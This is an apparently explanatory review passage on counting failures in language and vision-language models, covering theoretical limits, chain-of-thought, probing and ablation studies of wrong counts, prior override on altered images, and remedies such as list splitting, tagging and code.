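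These proofs depend heavily on the details of the model. The four-layer construction relies on information about positions. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers with fixed numerical precision and no such information cannot compute parity or any other count that resets to zero each time it reaches a fixed number.

Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn theirs, and Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why. They prove that when inputs are long, tiny random changes to the parameters of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually turn it into a much less sensitive function. Training therefore has to find parameters within a very small region, and a model that ends up just outside it may do well on short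 strings but fail on long ones. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the damage from small parameter changes grew steadily with length for parity. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

### Why written steps help

Chain of thought replaces one sensitive computation with many simple ones. To count the a's in a a b a c a, a model can write a running total: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. For each number it needs only the previous total and the next item. Attention can concentrate on those two positions instead of spreading over the whole list, and the MLP block only has to add one or nothing, so it never has to invert a small fraction. For parity, the model can similarly write whether the count so far is odd or even. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step then has a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the input. When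 they trained transformers this way, the solutions were no longer brittle, even at lengths of around 300.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chain of thought for parity must grow in proportion to the length of the string. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that each attention head reads exactly one position, but the paper's experiments with ordinary training on strings of up to 500 symbols agree with the result. Models still succeeded when they wrote down only every second or third running result, but failed when the gaps were much larger. Writing rows of dots instead of running results helped much less, even when the rows were longer than the input. Extra computing time is therefore not enough; the model needs to write down useful intermediate results.

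Large models show a similar benefit. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 short records in long passages and asked models to count them, with and without reasoning. The median accuracy without reasoning across 12 groups of models, in passages of about 1,000 tokens, was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. Over all the lengths and counts they tested, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

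Shan and colleagues also examined attention in two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When these models answered directly, the relevant heads spread their attention over all the records. When the models reasoned, heads attended to each record in turn as the models listed it. With reasoning, the internal vectors for successive counts were also easier to tell apart. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier identified the running count from them 98% of the time with reasoning and 46% without.

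A long chain of steps has its own weakness, because a model can make a mistake at any of them. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is about

(1 − γ)^N.

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each record, and the errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting all of 20 records right and a 37% chance with 100. Shan and colleagues found that reasoning became less accurate when many records were spread over a long passage. This would happen if each record was harder to find there.

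Small models can fail in cruder ways. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B write out its steps as it counted, its errors still grew with the length of the list. On a list of 25 zeros and ones, it wrote a short Python program to count the ones and then made up the program's output, giving 10 instead of 11. On a list of 20 numbers, it went through the items one by one but added a 2 that wasn't in the list.

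### How far the theorems reach

Most of these proofs concern what happens as lists grow without limit. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that is right on every input up to that length. The strongest impossibility results cover only one layer. Yehudai and colleagues expect theirs to hold for more layers but have not proved it. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers models in which every position can see the whole input, which is not true of models that write text. It describes the solutions that training has to find, not the training process.

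Large models also fail on much shorter lists than the theorems would lead us to expect. None of the results rules out counting 20 records in one pass with dozens of layers, yet most of the models that Shan and colleagues tested could not do it. Gemma's list of zeros and ones had only two different items, so crowding can't explain that error either. Training may be a better explanation, since predicting ordinary text rarely requires counting a long list in a single step.

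The format of a list can matter as much as its length. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 counted up to about 317 items exactly, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The theorems treat items as abstract symbols and don't account for punctuation, so a limit that changes this much with the separator must depend partly on what the model has learned about particular kinds of text. The theorems also don't imply that a model that answers wrongly has lost count internally. Shan and colleagues could decode fairly accurately how many records Qwen3-8B had passed, even when it answered without reasoning.

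## Counting the items in a list: correct counts inside wrong answers

If a model's vectors contain the right count but its answer is wrong, the error must arise between the two. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked for that error with a very simple list, the word "apple" repeated ten times and separated by spaces. The prompt asked how often the word appeared. Venkatesh always took the highest-scoring token, so each model gave the same answer on every run. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered 10.

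Neither tokenization nor a crowded vocabulary can explain these errors, because each "apple" is exactly one token and the list contains nothing else. Llama-3.2-1B gave the right answer for a list of ten different words. With apples, its answer stayed at 8 as the list grew from 8 to 15. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 for a list of ten apples and kept giving that answer until the list had more than about 30.

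Venkatesh trained linear probes to predict the number of apples from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true count (R² > 0.99) from the first layer on. In some middle layers the probes were more accurate for repeated apples (average error 0.09 to 0.25) than for different words (0.29 to 0.52), even though the model got the apples wrong and the different words right.

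However, these probes could succeed even if no part of the model had counted the apples. Venkatesh used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and each extra apple made the prompt one token longer. If the vectors encode the prompt's length, a probe could predict the number of apples from that length.

### The block that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each part of the late layers to find where the wrong answer comes from. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the top number going into layer 14 was 12. The attention part of that layer left it at 12, and the MLP block changed it to 8, which stayed on top until the end. In all three failing models, an MLP block between 85% and 93% of the way through the network put the wrong answer on top, where it stayed. The top number changed more often in Llama-3.2-3B. The MLP block of layer 22 put 14 on top, layer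 24 replaced it with 10, and the MLP block of layer 26 brought back 14.

Venkatesh describes this as a block overwriting a correct count, but the number the late block replaced was usually wrong too. In the 3B model, the description seems to fit only lists of exactly ten apples. The top number going into layer 26 was 6 for seven apples, 8 for nine, and 10 for ten, eleven and twelve, so it followed the true count only loosely. In the 1B model, the top number was 12 for every list from 8 to 15 apples.

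Ablation is a better test of what the block does. When Venkatesh set the output of the layer-14 block to zero in the 1B model, the answer for 9, 10 or 11 apples was still 8, and for 12 or 15 apples it became 16. None of the answers was right. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the output of the layer-26 block with its average over lists of different words. The answers for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples were then 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three of these are right and the others are off by one. Unlike the 1B result, this shows that something close to the true count can reach the model's output when the block doesn't interfere.

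The errors also depend on small details of the prompt. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, the 3B model correctly answered 10, and the layer-26 block now pushed towards the right answer. Two of four rewordings of the question also produced a 10. Commas did not help the 1B model count the apples, and they changed its correct answer for ten different words to 14, but it could count ten repetitions of the digit 0 or 1. Venkatesh reports that commas fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer in one experiment but not in another. These errors look like prior override, with one kind of list triggering one particular number, but Venkatesh did not trace the pattern to anything in the training data.

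When a banana replaced one apple in the middle of the list, none of the five models, including the two better counters, gave the correct answer, nine. Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10, although in 10 of its 36 layers the banana received two to four times as much attention as the average apple. Venkatesh concludes that the model detects the banana but fails to use this in its answer. But extra attention to an unusual word doesn't show that any layer computed that nine apples were left, so this could equally be a computation failure. With two bananas, the answer did change from 10, and Venkatesh counts any such change as detection, even if the new answer is wrong.

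### Counts that the output head does not read

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gives a different reason why a count might not reach the output. The output head scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a row w, which it has learned for that token. Suppose that one more item in the list moves the final vector by a distance δ in some direction c, where c has length one. The score of a digit then changes by

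δ (w · c) = δ |w| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the digit's row and the count direction. If they are at right angles, the cosine is zero, and the digit's score stays the same however many items the list has. A probe can still read the count, because it learns a row of its own that doesn't have to match any digit's.

Garcia tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, using passages that mention cats and similar animals and asking how many cats there are. The passages varied in length independently of the number of cats, so a probe could not get the count from the length. Probes again reached an R² above 0.99. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the output head's rows for numbers was at most 0.032 at every layer and averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to write gave 0.115, which shows that information can line up with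 the output head when the model uses it. The count probe's cosines were also tiny in Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues likewise attribute errors on single-digit counts to a geometric bottleneck between the count and the output.

Training may explain the mismatch. Every context in which a digit comes next shapes that digit's row, and most of these contexts, such as dates and numbered lists, involve no counting. When Garcia trained the digit rows on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7, the cosine hardly changed and counting got worse. Training them on counting questions raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028, and accuracy from about 25% to 52%.

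Garcia then compared two repairs. The first retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9, which have 36,864 parameters in total. The second left the output head alone and added small trainable matrices, with 7.67 million parameters, to the parts of the attention layers that compute queries and values. Their accuracy depended heavily on how Garcia tested them:

| Qwen3-8B | Next token, digits only | Next token, any token | Free writing |
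|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Added attention matrices | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

In the first column, the test ignores every token except the nine digits. In the last column, the model writes freely and the first number it writes is taken as its answer. The retrained rows failed in that test because the model tended to begin with words rather than a digit. For the 60.3% in the middle column, Garcia trained the rows specifically to outscore all other tokens. The version tested in free writing did not have this training. The 83.1% covers a mixture of counting letters, counting things and adding. On counting things alone, the model with the attention repair was right about 96% of the time when writing freely.

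The unrepaired model's score varies even more. Qwen3-8B scored 0.1% when it had 15 tokens to continue a bare prompt, and it often used them on phrases like "Let's see". It scored 38.8% on a different test of free writing and 88.7% on varied everyday questions in chat format. In many of the apparent counting failures, then, the model failed to start its answer with a digit.

The everyday questions also weaken the case that the angle between the count direction and the digit rows causes the wrong answers. Garcia found an average cosine of only 0.015 on these questions too, even though the model usually answered them correctly, so the model must have had some way of getting the count to the output that this measure misses. The cosine also depends on how the count direction is estimated. Using the shift in the average vector between counts, Garcia got 0.038, about three times the random level.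 Small cosines may still explain part of the problem, since reading the answer from a probe raised accuracy on the everyday questions from 88.7% to 96.3%.

The success of the attention repair doesn't show that the fault lies in attention, either, because fine-tuning can teach a model a new way to reach the answer without fixing the old one. In a comparison with one training run per variant, adding matrices to the MLP blocks gave 96% in free writing, and adding them to the queries and values gave 63.5%.

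Garcia's account doesn't cover every problem with a numerical answer. On school maths problems with single-digit answers, the probes' R² was close to zero. Apparently the vectors don't contain the answer to a multi-step problem before the model starts working on it, so there is no answer in them for the output head to misread.

### Different models, different wrong numbers

If all models shared a single fault, they should make similar errors. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026). They gave the same 1,300 prompts to seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items, which the model had to count. Depending on the prompt, the items were common English words, rare English words, words in other languages or random strings.

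Qwen2.5-32B tended to answer with even numbers. On lists of common words, it was right every time for ten items but only 5% of the time for eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Its accuracy was 75% for twelve items, 25% for thirteen, 85% for fourteen and zero for fifteen, where it usually answered 14. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B's clustered on a few values such as 8, 9 and 11. Given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models, a classifier identified the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

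A model's family and size don't reliably predict these habits. Gemma 2 9B lacked the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers, and Qwen2.5-72B had it only weakly. Qwen2.5-32B had the preference before it was trained to follow instructions, and that training strengthened the preference. Tokenization doesn't explain the errors here either. The random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet all seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting them. Random strings may be easier to tell apart, which could outweigh any harm from the extra tokens.

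Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer, using lists of common words. On the lists that a model had got wrong, the probes recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. Common words are usually one token each, so the length of the prompt may have helped these probes, as it may have helped Venkatesh's. Surprisingly, probes trained to predict the model's own answer were right on only 40% to 76% of the same lists, even though the model was about to give that answer.

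A probe trained on Qwen2.5-32B's vectors for lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about ten for every list of 11 to 15. A probe trained on all lengths but one predicted the missing length fairly well. The model's vectors therefore don't seem to contain a single quantity that keeps growing in one direction as the list gets longer.

To find out whether the same error has the same cause in different models, Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses its effect at half strength. This corrected about 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers on lists of 11, 13 or 15 items and 25% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's. An earlier trial on eight of Gemma's errors had suggested a rate of about 69%, so a few hand-picked examples can be very misleading. The change is not a useful repair even for Qwen, because it broke 182 correct answers while fixing 84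 wrong ones.

Telling the models to list the items before giving the number worked far better. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were then right on 97% to 100% of lists of 10 to 15 items. Reasoning in general may not be enough, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes a chain of thought by default, kept the preference for even numbers and scored lower on common words than Qwen2.5-32B. Perhaps it didn't always go through the items one by one. The preference can also appear in practical work. It was just as strong in Qwen2.5-32B when the prompt asked how many arguments the model would pass to a software tool.

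### How the three explanations fit together

In all three studies, researchers could often decode the true count even when the model's answer was wrong. Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues also find that the wrong number takes over late in the network, as Datta and colleagues found for letters. They disagree about why the true count doesn't reach the answer. According to Venkatesh, a late block replaces a count that was on its way to the output. According to Garcia, the count is in a form that the output head can't use. Ait Hou and colleagues doubt that there is a single mechanism, since a repair that helps with an error in one model may hardly affect the same error in another.

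The first two explanations are compatible. If the count has little effect on the digits' scores, a small habitual push from a late block can decide which digit the model outputs. A small push can be enough because the rows for different digits point in similar directions, so their scores tend to be close. Garcia found an average cosine of 0.735 between digit rows in Qwen3-8B, and Ait Hou and colleagues found 0.865 between the rows for 1 and 2 in Qwen2.5-32B. Venkatesh's ablations suggest that how much each explanation contributes differs between models. With its late block removed, Llama-3.2-1B still gave wrong answers, as it would if the count had no route to the output, but Llama-3.2-3B came close to the right answers, so its count must have been able to reach the output.

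The weakest evidence comes from the logit lens. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, found it unreliable for decoding numbers. If Garcia is right, this is expected, because the logit lens decodes a middle layer with the same output head that fails to pick up the count. The 12 that Venkatesh saw in Llama-3.2-1B may therefore have little to do with any count inside the model.

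The three studies have no model in common, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between models. Running all three sets of tests on the same models and prompts would help show how much. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, because outside researchers can't inspect the vectors of closed models. A frontier model that counts 300 items correctly and then fails, as Claude Fable 5 did, may fail for other reasons.

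### A count that a model uses well

Anthropic's researchers can look inside their own models, and they have studied a counting task that one of them does well. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and to continue one correctly, a model has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to

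1. count the characters since the last line break, although its input consists of tokens,
2. compare this count with the width of the earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and
3. check whether the next word fits.

For widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model put its line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

A linear probe could read the number of characters with an R² of 0.985, much as in the models that fail at counting apples. But the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without the very long vectors that a straight line would need for large counts.

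The curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with the curve for the line width, with a small offset. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is a few characters short of the full width. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the room left. Late in the network, the model represents the room left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Perpendicular directions, which Garcia blames for counting failures, help here because they keep the two quantities separate.

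Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. They replaced the six-dimensional part of its vectors with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed to match. The count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters in the early layers. The researchers could also disrupt the prediction by inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to program code, into ordinary text. These characters drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had a much smaller effect.

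Two differences from counting apples may explain why this works so well. First, text with fixed line widths is common in training data, so models get a lot of practice, and even one with 70 million parameters learns to predict some of the breaks. Second, the model only has to use the count to decide whether to break the line, not state it, and training directly rewards correct decisions. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* used the same kind of text to study open models and found internal features that also respond most strongly at particular positions in a line.

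If counts of list items also lie on a curve, that would explain why Ait Hou and colleagues' probe failed on lists longer than those it was trained on, since a straight line can fit part of a curve well but miss the rest. It could also explain how Qwen3-8B answered most of Garcia's everyday questions correctly despite the tiny cosines, because Garcia's main measure compares the digit rows with one straight direction at a time. Nobody has yet shown that the failing models store their counts on a curve.

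### Splitting a long list into parts

Since small counts are more reliable than large ones, an obvious remedy is to split a long list and add up the parts. Hasani and colleagues tested this on lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple". Without help, Qwen2.5-7B became less certain of its answers above about ten items and drifted towards round numbers, giving 15 for 16 items and 20 for 21 or 22. The researchers then placed vertical bars in the lists and told the models to write down the count for each part before the total. The parts had 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To separate the two changes, they also tried the bars without written steps and written steps without the bars:

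| Model and list length | Plain list | Steps only | Bars only | Bars and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that neither change is enough without the other. This holds for GPT-4o and most of the open models, but each change helped Gemini a lot by itself. On lists of more than 20 items, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, did better with bars alone than with bars and steps. The "steps only" prompt was just an instruction to count step by step, which may be why it helped so much less than Ait Hou and colleagues' instruction to list every item. Ait Hou and colleagues also used much shorter lists.

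To look inside the models, the researchers used CountScope, a tool from the earlier paper *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. It copies the vector of one token into an otherwise blank counting prompt and checks which number the model gives. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last item and the last comma of each part held the count for that part, and the count started again after each bar. This suggests why bars alone can make counting worse. If a model just reports the largest count it has reached, it will give the size of the largest part. On shorter lists with bars, 44% of Llama 3 8B's errors were exactly that number.

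Written steps let the model collect these partial counts and add them. Hasani and colleagues showed this by swapping vectors between two answers. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B has written partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 for one list and 5, 6 and 3 for another, so the totals should be 19 and 14. Swapping the second part's vectors in the middle-to-late layers, without changing the written text, makes the totals 21 and 12, the sums with the 4 and the 6 exchanged. The model was adding the numbers held in its internal vectors, even where they differed from the written digits.

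The earlier paper found that small counts appear in lower layers, and Hasani and colleagues take this to suggest that a model's depth limits how far it can count in one pass. Deeper models did count further in their tests, but those models also differed in size and training. Splitting the list gets around such a limit only if each part is small enough, so someone has to know how far the model can count reliably and place the bars accordingly. Most of the remaining errors came from counting the parts rather than adding them. GPT-4o added its partial counts correctly every time but miscounted some parts, so parts smaller than 15 to 25 items might have raised its accuracy further.

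## Counting objects and parts in pictures

A written list reaches a language model with its items already divided into tokens, but a vision encoder divides a picture into small squares, regardless of where objects begin and end, and gives the language model one vector for each square. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, so each vector covers 32 by 32 pixels. Two small coins can share a vector if they fall in the same square, while a large dog may take up a hundred vectors.

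The encoder can lose a small object, such as a wisp of steam over a mug. It can also merge two objects that touch or overlap, because it doesn't have to record where one ends and the next begins.

### Whether the encoder loses the objects

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such losses explain miscounting by using pictures in which the losses should hardly occur. They showed Qwen3-VL-32B a small Go board with 36 places and sized each stone to fill exactly the part of the picture represented by one vector. The model had to count up to 20 black stones among white ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15. Yet a linear probe could detect from each vector whether there was a black stone in that place, and adding up the probe's results gave counts that were off by less than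 0.1 stones on average. The encoder's output therefore contained the information needed to count practically every stone, so the error arose later.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has the right quantity internally but can't turn it into a number word. As with the letter counts, the probe doesn't show this, because the researchers did the adding and the model may never have done it. A tiny model that the researchers trained themselves gives better evidence. Its training pictures had at most 49 stones, but its training texts had up to 99 characters to count. When shown 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number. It could still judge whether a picture and a list had the same number of items with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

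*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, tested on pictures of one to nine separate shapes. Most types of probe recovered the true count with scores above 80%, even though the weakest model, InternVL2-1B, answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. On one set of pictures, the researchers raised that model's accuracy from about 27% to 46% by pushing its vectors away from the probe's direction for the wrong answer and towards the direction for the right one. The directions therefore affect the answer, but the researchers had to know the right count to choose which direction to push towards.

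They also trained probes to detect likely errors, and told the model its answer was wrong whenever a probe flagged it. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average. In three of the four models, challenging every answer worked about as well.

Most of these pictures were deliberately clean. In a photo where objects overlap or hide each other, the encoder may lose more of them.

### The five-legged dog

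Even when the encoder passes on the right information, the model can still give the answer it would have given without looking. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with pictures of familiar things that had one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg, an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, or a chessboard with an extra row. The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones. The average would be about 11% without a set of optical illusions, where a model could score 50% by guessing between yes and no. On animals with an extra leg, the average was 2%. Most of the errors on altered pictures came from giving the answer that was right for the ordinary version, which the models did 76% of the time.

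Suppose a user shows a model a picture of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs it has, and the model answers four. One possible explanation is poor perception. The fifth leg is thin and close to another, so the encoder merges the two, which makes four a reasonable answer. The other is prior override, in which the encoder registers the fifth leg but the language model recognises a dog and gives the usual number of legs for a dog.

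The perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't show which of these explanations is right, because a model could answer correctly without looking at the legs. Vo and colleagues also asked, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all seven kinds of picture, the models answered such questions correctly for only 25% of the altered versions. But a model that couldn't see the fifth leg would also say yes, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right either.

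A probe on the vision encoder can distinguish between two explanations, that the encoder loses the extra leg or that the model's prior knowledge overrides it. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes to count legs from the encoders' vectors, and the probes were right 95% of the time. At least in those encoders, the extra leg was not lost, so prior override is the better explanation. However, the five models that did so badly are all closed, and the result doesn't directly cover their encoders. A probe might also pick up traces of the editing instead of the leg itself.

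A second control supports the same explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. The parts to be counted were the same, but the pictures had less in them to suggest a familiar scene. Weak visual perception may still explain some of the improvement, since a leg is easier to make out against a blank background.

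Fine-tuning can also make the right count available. The models in *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) scored close to zero on Vo and colleagues' pictures of three-legged animals. The researchers fine-tuned copies of these models on synthetic leg-counting pictures, then used the copies' internal vectors to adjust the last 12 layers of the originals. This partly restored the correct count, most clearly in the Qwen models.

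### Newer models on altered pictures

Some models have improved a lot on Vo and colleagues' test. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* reports scores of 77% for the developer's own model, Seed2.0 Pro, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lan, Sun and colleagues' *SABRE* (2026) reports 60% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The differences between developers are surprisingly large for models of similar general ability. The test has been public since May 2025, so some developers may have trained their models on pictures like the ones in it.

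New pictures are therefore a better check. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small numbers of parts, and tested 16 models on them with multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The open model Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. In about 77% of the errors, the models gave the number of parts the object usually has.

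People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures come from majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes. In Vo and colleagues' test, people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96%.

Models were much worse at detecting a missing part than an extra one, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added. They may learn to give the usual number from ordinary photos. When a dog is photographed from the side, often only three legs are visible, but "four" is still the right answer to how many it has.

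Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make models rely more on the picture:

- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some pictures had been edited also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.
- Increasing the models' attention to the relevant parts raised it by 3.3 points, although the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

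Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. No change closed more than a small part of the gap. The main scores come from models with reasoning switched off, but switching it on helped only modestly, which suggests that the lack of reasoning isn't the main reason for those scores.

Lan and colleagues' own set is harder still. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 14% and 26% on pictures of things with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash still had the highest score of the six, possibly because its answers vary between runs and because human reviewers could correct questions and pictures after the selection.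 Results were similar with edited real photos instead of generated images, at 6 of 20 correct.

### Small numbers at a glance, larger ones with a scan

People can recognise up to about four objects, such as a dog's legs, without counting them, which psychologists call subitizing. For larger numbers, they have to estimate or count. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how children learn to point at each object while saying the next number word, and to move counted objects aside.

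Jia and colleagues measured how many black dots on a white background nine models can count before their accuracy falls below 80%. The limit was about 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these estimates are rough, and several models could do some hidden reasoning before they answered. Still, 150 is far more than a person can count at a glance, so the comparison with subitizing doesn't fit every model. But even Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in only 52% of photos with 8 to 80 objects. Real scenes seem to be hard mainly because the model has to find the objects and tell them apart.

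Eight of the 17 tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* involve counting things such as separate fields in an aerial view, closed loops in a tangle of rope, or brush strokes that match a given one. The researchers first drew each puzzle as an exact diagram and then had an image generator turn it into a realistic scene. GPT-5.5, the best model, got 8 of the 40 counting questions right.

For each model, the researchers compared its answers with the true counts by fitting a line,

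answer = a + b × true count.

A perfect counter would have a slope b of 1, but every model's slope was well below that. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, ten more objects in the picture would add only five to the answer. The models' lines fell further below the true count as it rose, so the models missed more objects in crowded scenes. A model that always guessed the same middling number would also have a low slope, but it would overcount in sparse scenes.

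The three human participants, who got nearly everything right, took about 34 seconds per question and could look back at any part of the picture. A model's encoder processes the picture once. The model can attend to the resulting vectors again while it reasons, but this seems to help little. With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% on the whole test, the same as it scored without seeing the pictures. Raising the effort to the maximum increased its accuracy to 10.6% and cost nearly a hundred times as much per question.

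### Pointing, marking and zooming

If models lack a way to go through objects one by one, the methods that children use might help. Jia and colleagues let each model place numbered tags on a picture by giving coordinates. A simple program drew the tags and returned the picture, and the model could then add any it had missed before answering. The program couldn't recognise objects, so the model had to find them all itself. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models without tags and with them:

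| Model | Photos, 2–10 objects | Photos, 8–80 objects | Dots, up to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66% → 79% | 25% → 32% | 48% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% → 82% | 24% → 21% | 72% → 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89% → 87% | 52% → 45% | 100% → 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% → 66% | 12% → 12% | 48% → 18% |

On photos with few objects, tags helped four of the nine models, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was statistically clear. Adding a zoom, an eraser for counted objects and a coordinate grid did not consistently improve results further. Plain written reasoning sometimes worked better. On the crowded photos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 23% when it answered directly, 22% with tags and 41% when told to think step by step.

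The tags also show what went wrong. GPT-5 mini left 79% of the objects in dot pictures and crowded photos untagged, compared with 15% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one photo of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags correctly, missed one apple and answered 24. Tags help a model keep track of what it has counted, but they can't help it count an object it hasn't found. A model that points inaccurately may do worse with tags, since it may base its answer on them. Models rarely corrected their tags after seeing them on the picture.

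Training a model to point seems more promising. In *Getting to the Point* (2026), models fine-tuned to give each object's coordinates before the total were up to 11.9% more accurate on real images than models fine-tuned to give only the total. Vo and colleagues found that models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on their altered pictures, about twice the score of the five leading models.

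A model that relies on prior knowledge may not examine a picture closely. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, but it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%. Marking the picture doesn't necessarily help either. When Lan and colleagues added markers to regions of their altered pictures, Qwen 3.5 27B got 12 of 100 counts right, compared with 14 before.

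### Writing code to inspect the picture

A program can check every pixel of a picture without skipping or repeating any. *An Exam for Active Observers* also tested three coding agents, which are models that can write programs, run them and look at the results. Scores over all 17 tasks rose from 3.5% to 50.6% for Claude Fable 5, from 10.6% to 37.6% for GPT-5.5, and from 2.4% to 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These gains were much larger than those from tags or extra reasoning in the other tests, but all three agents remained far below the human average. Each question took them 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63.

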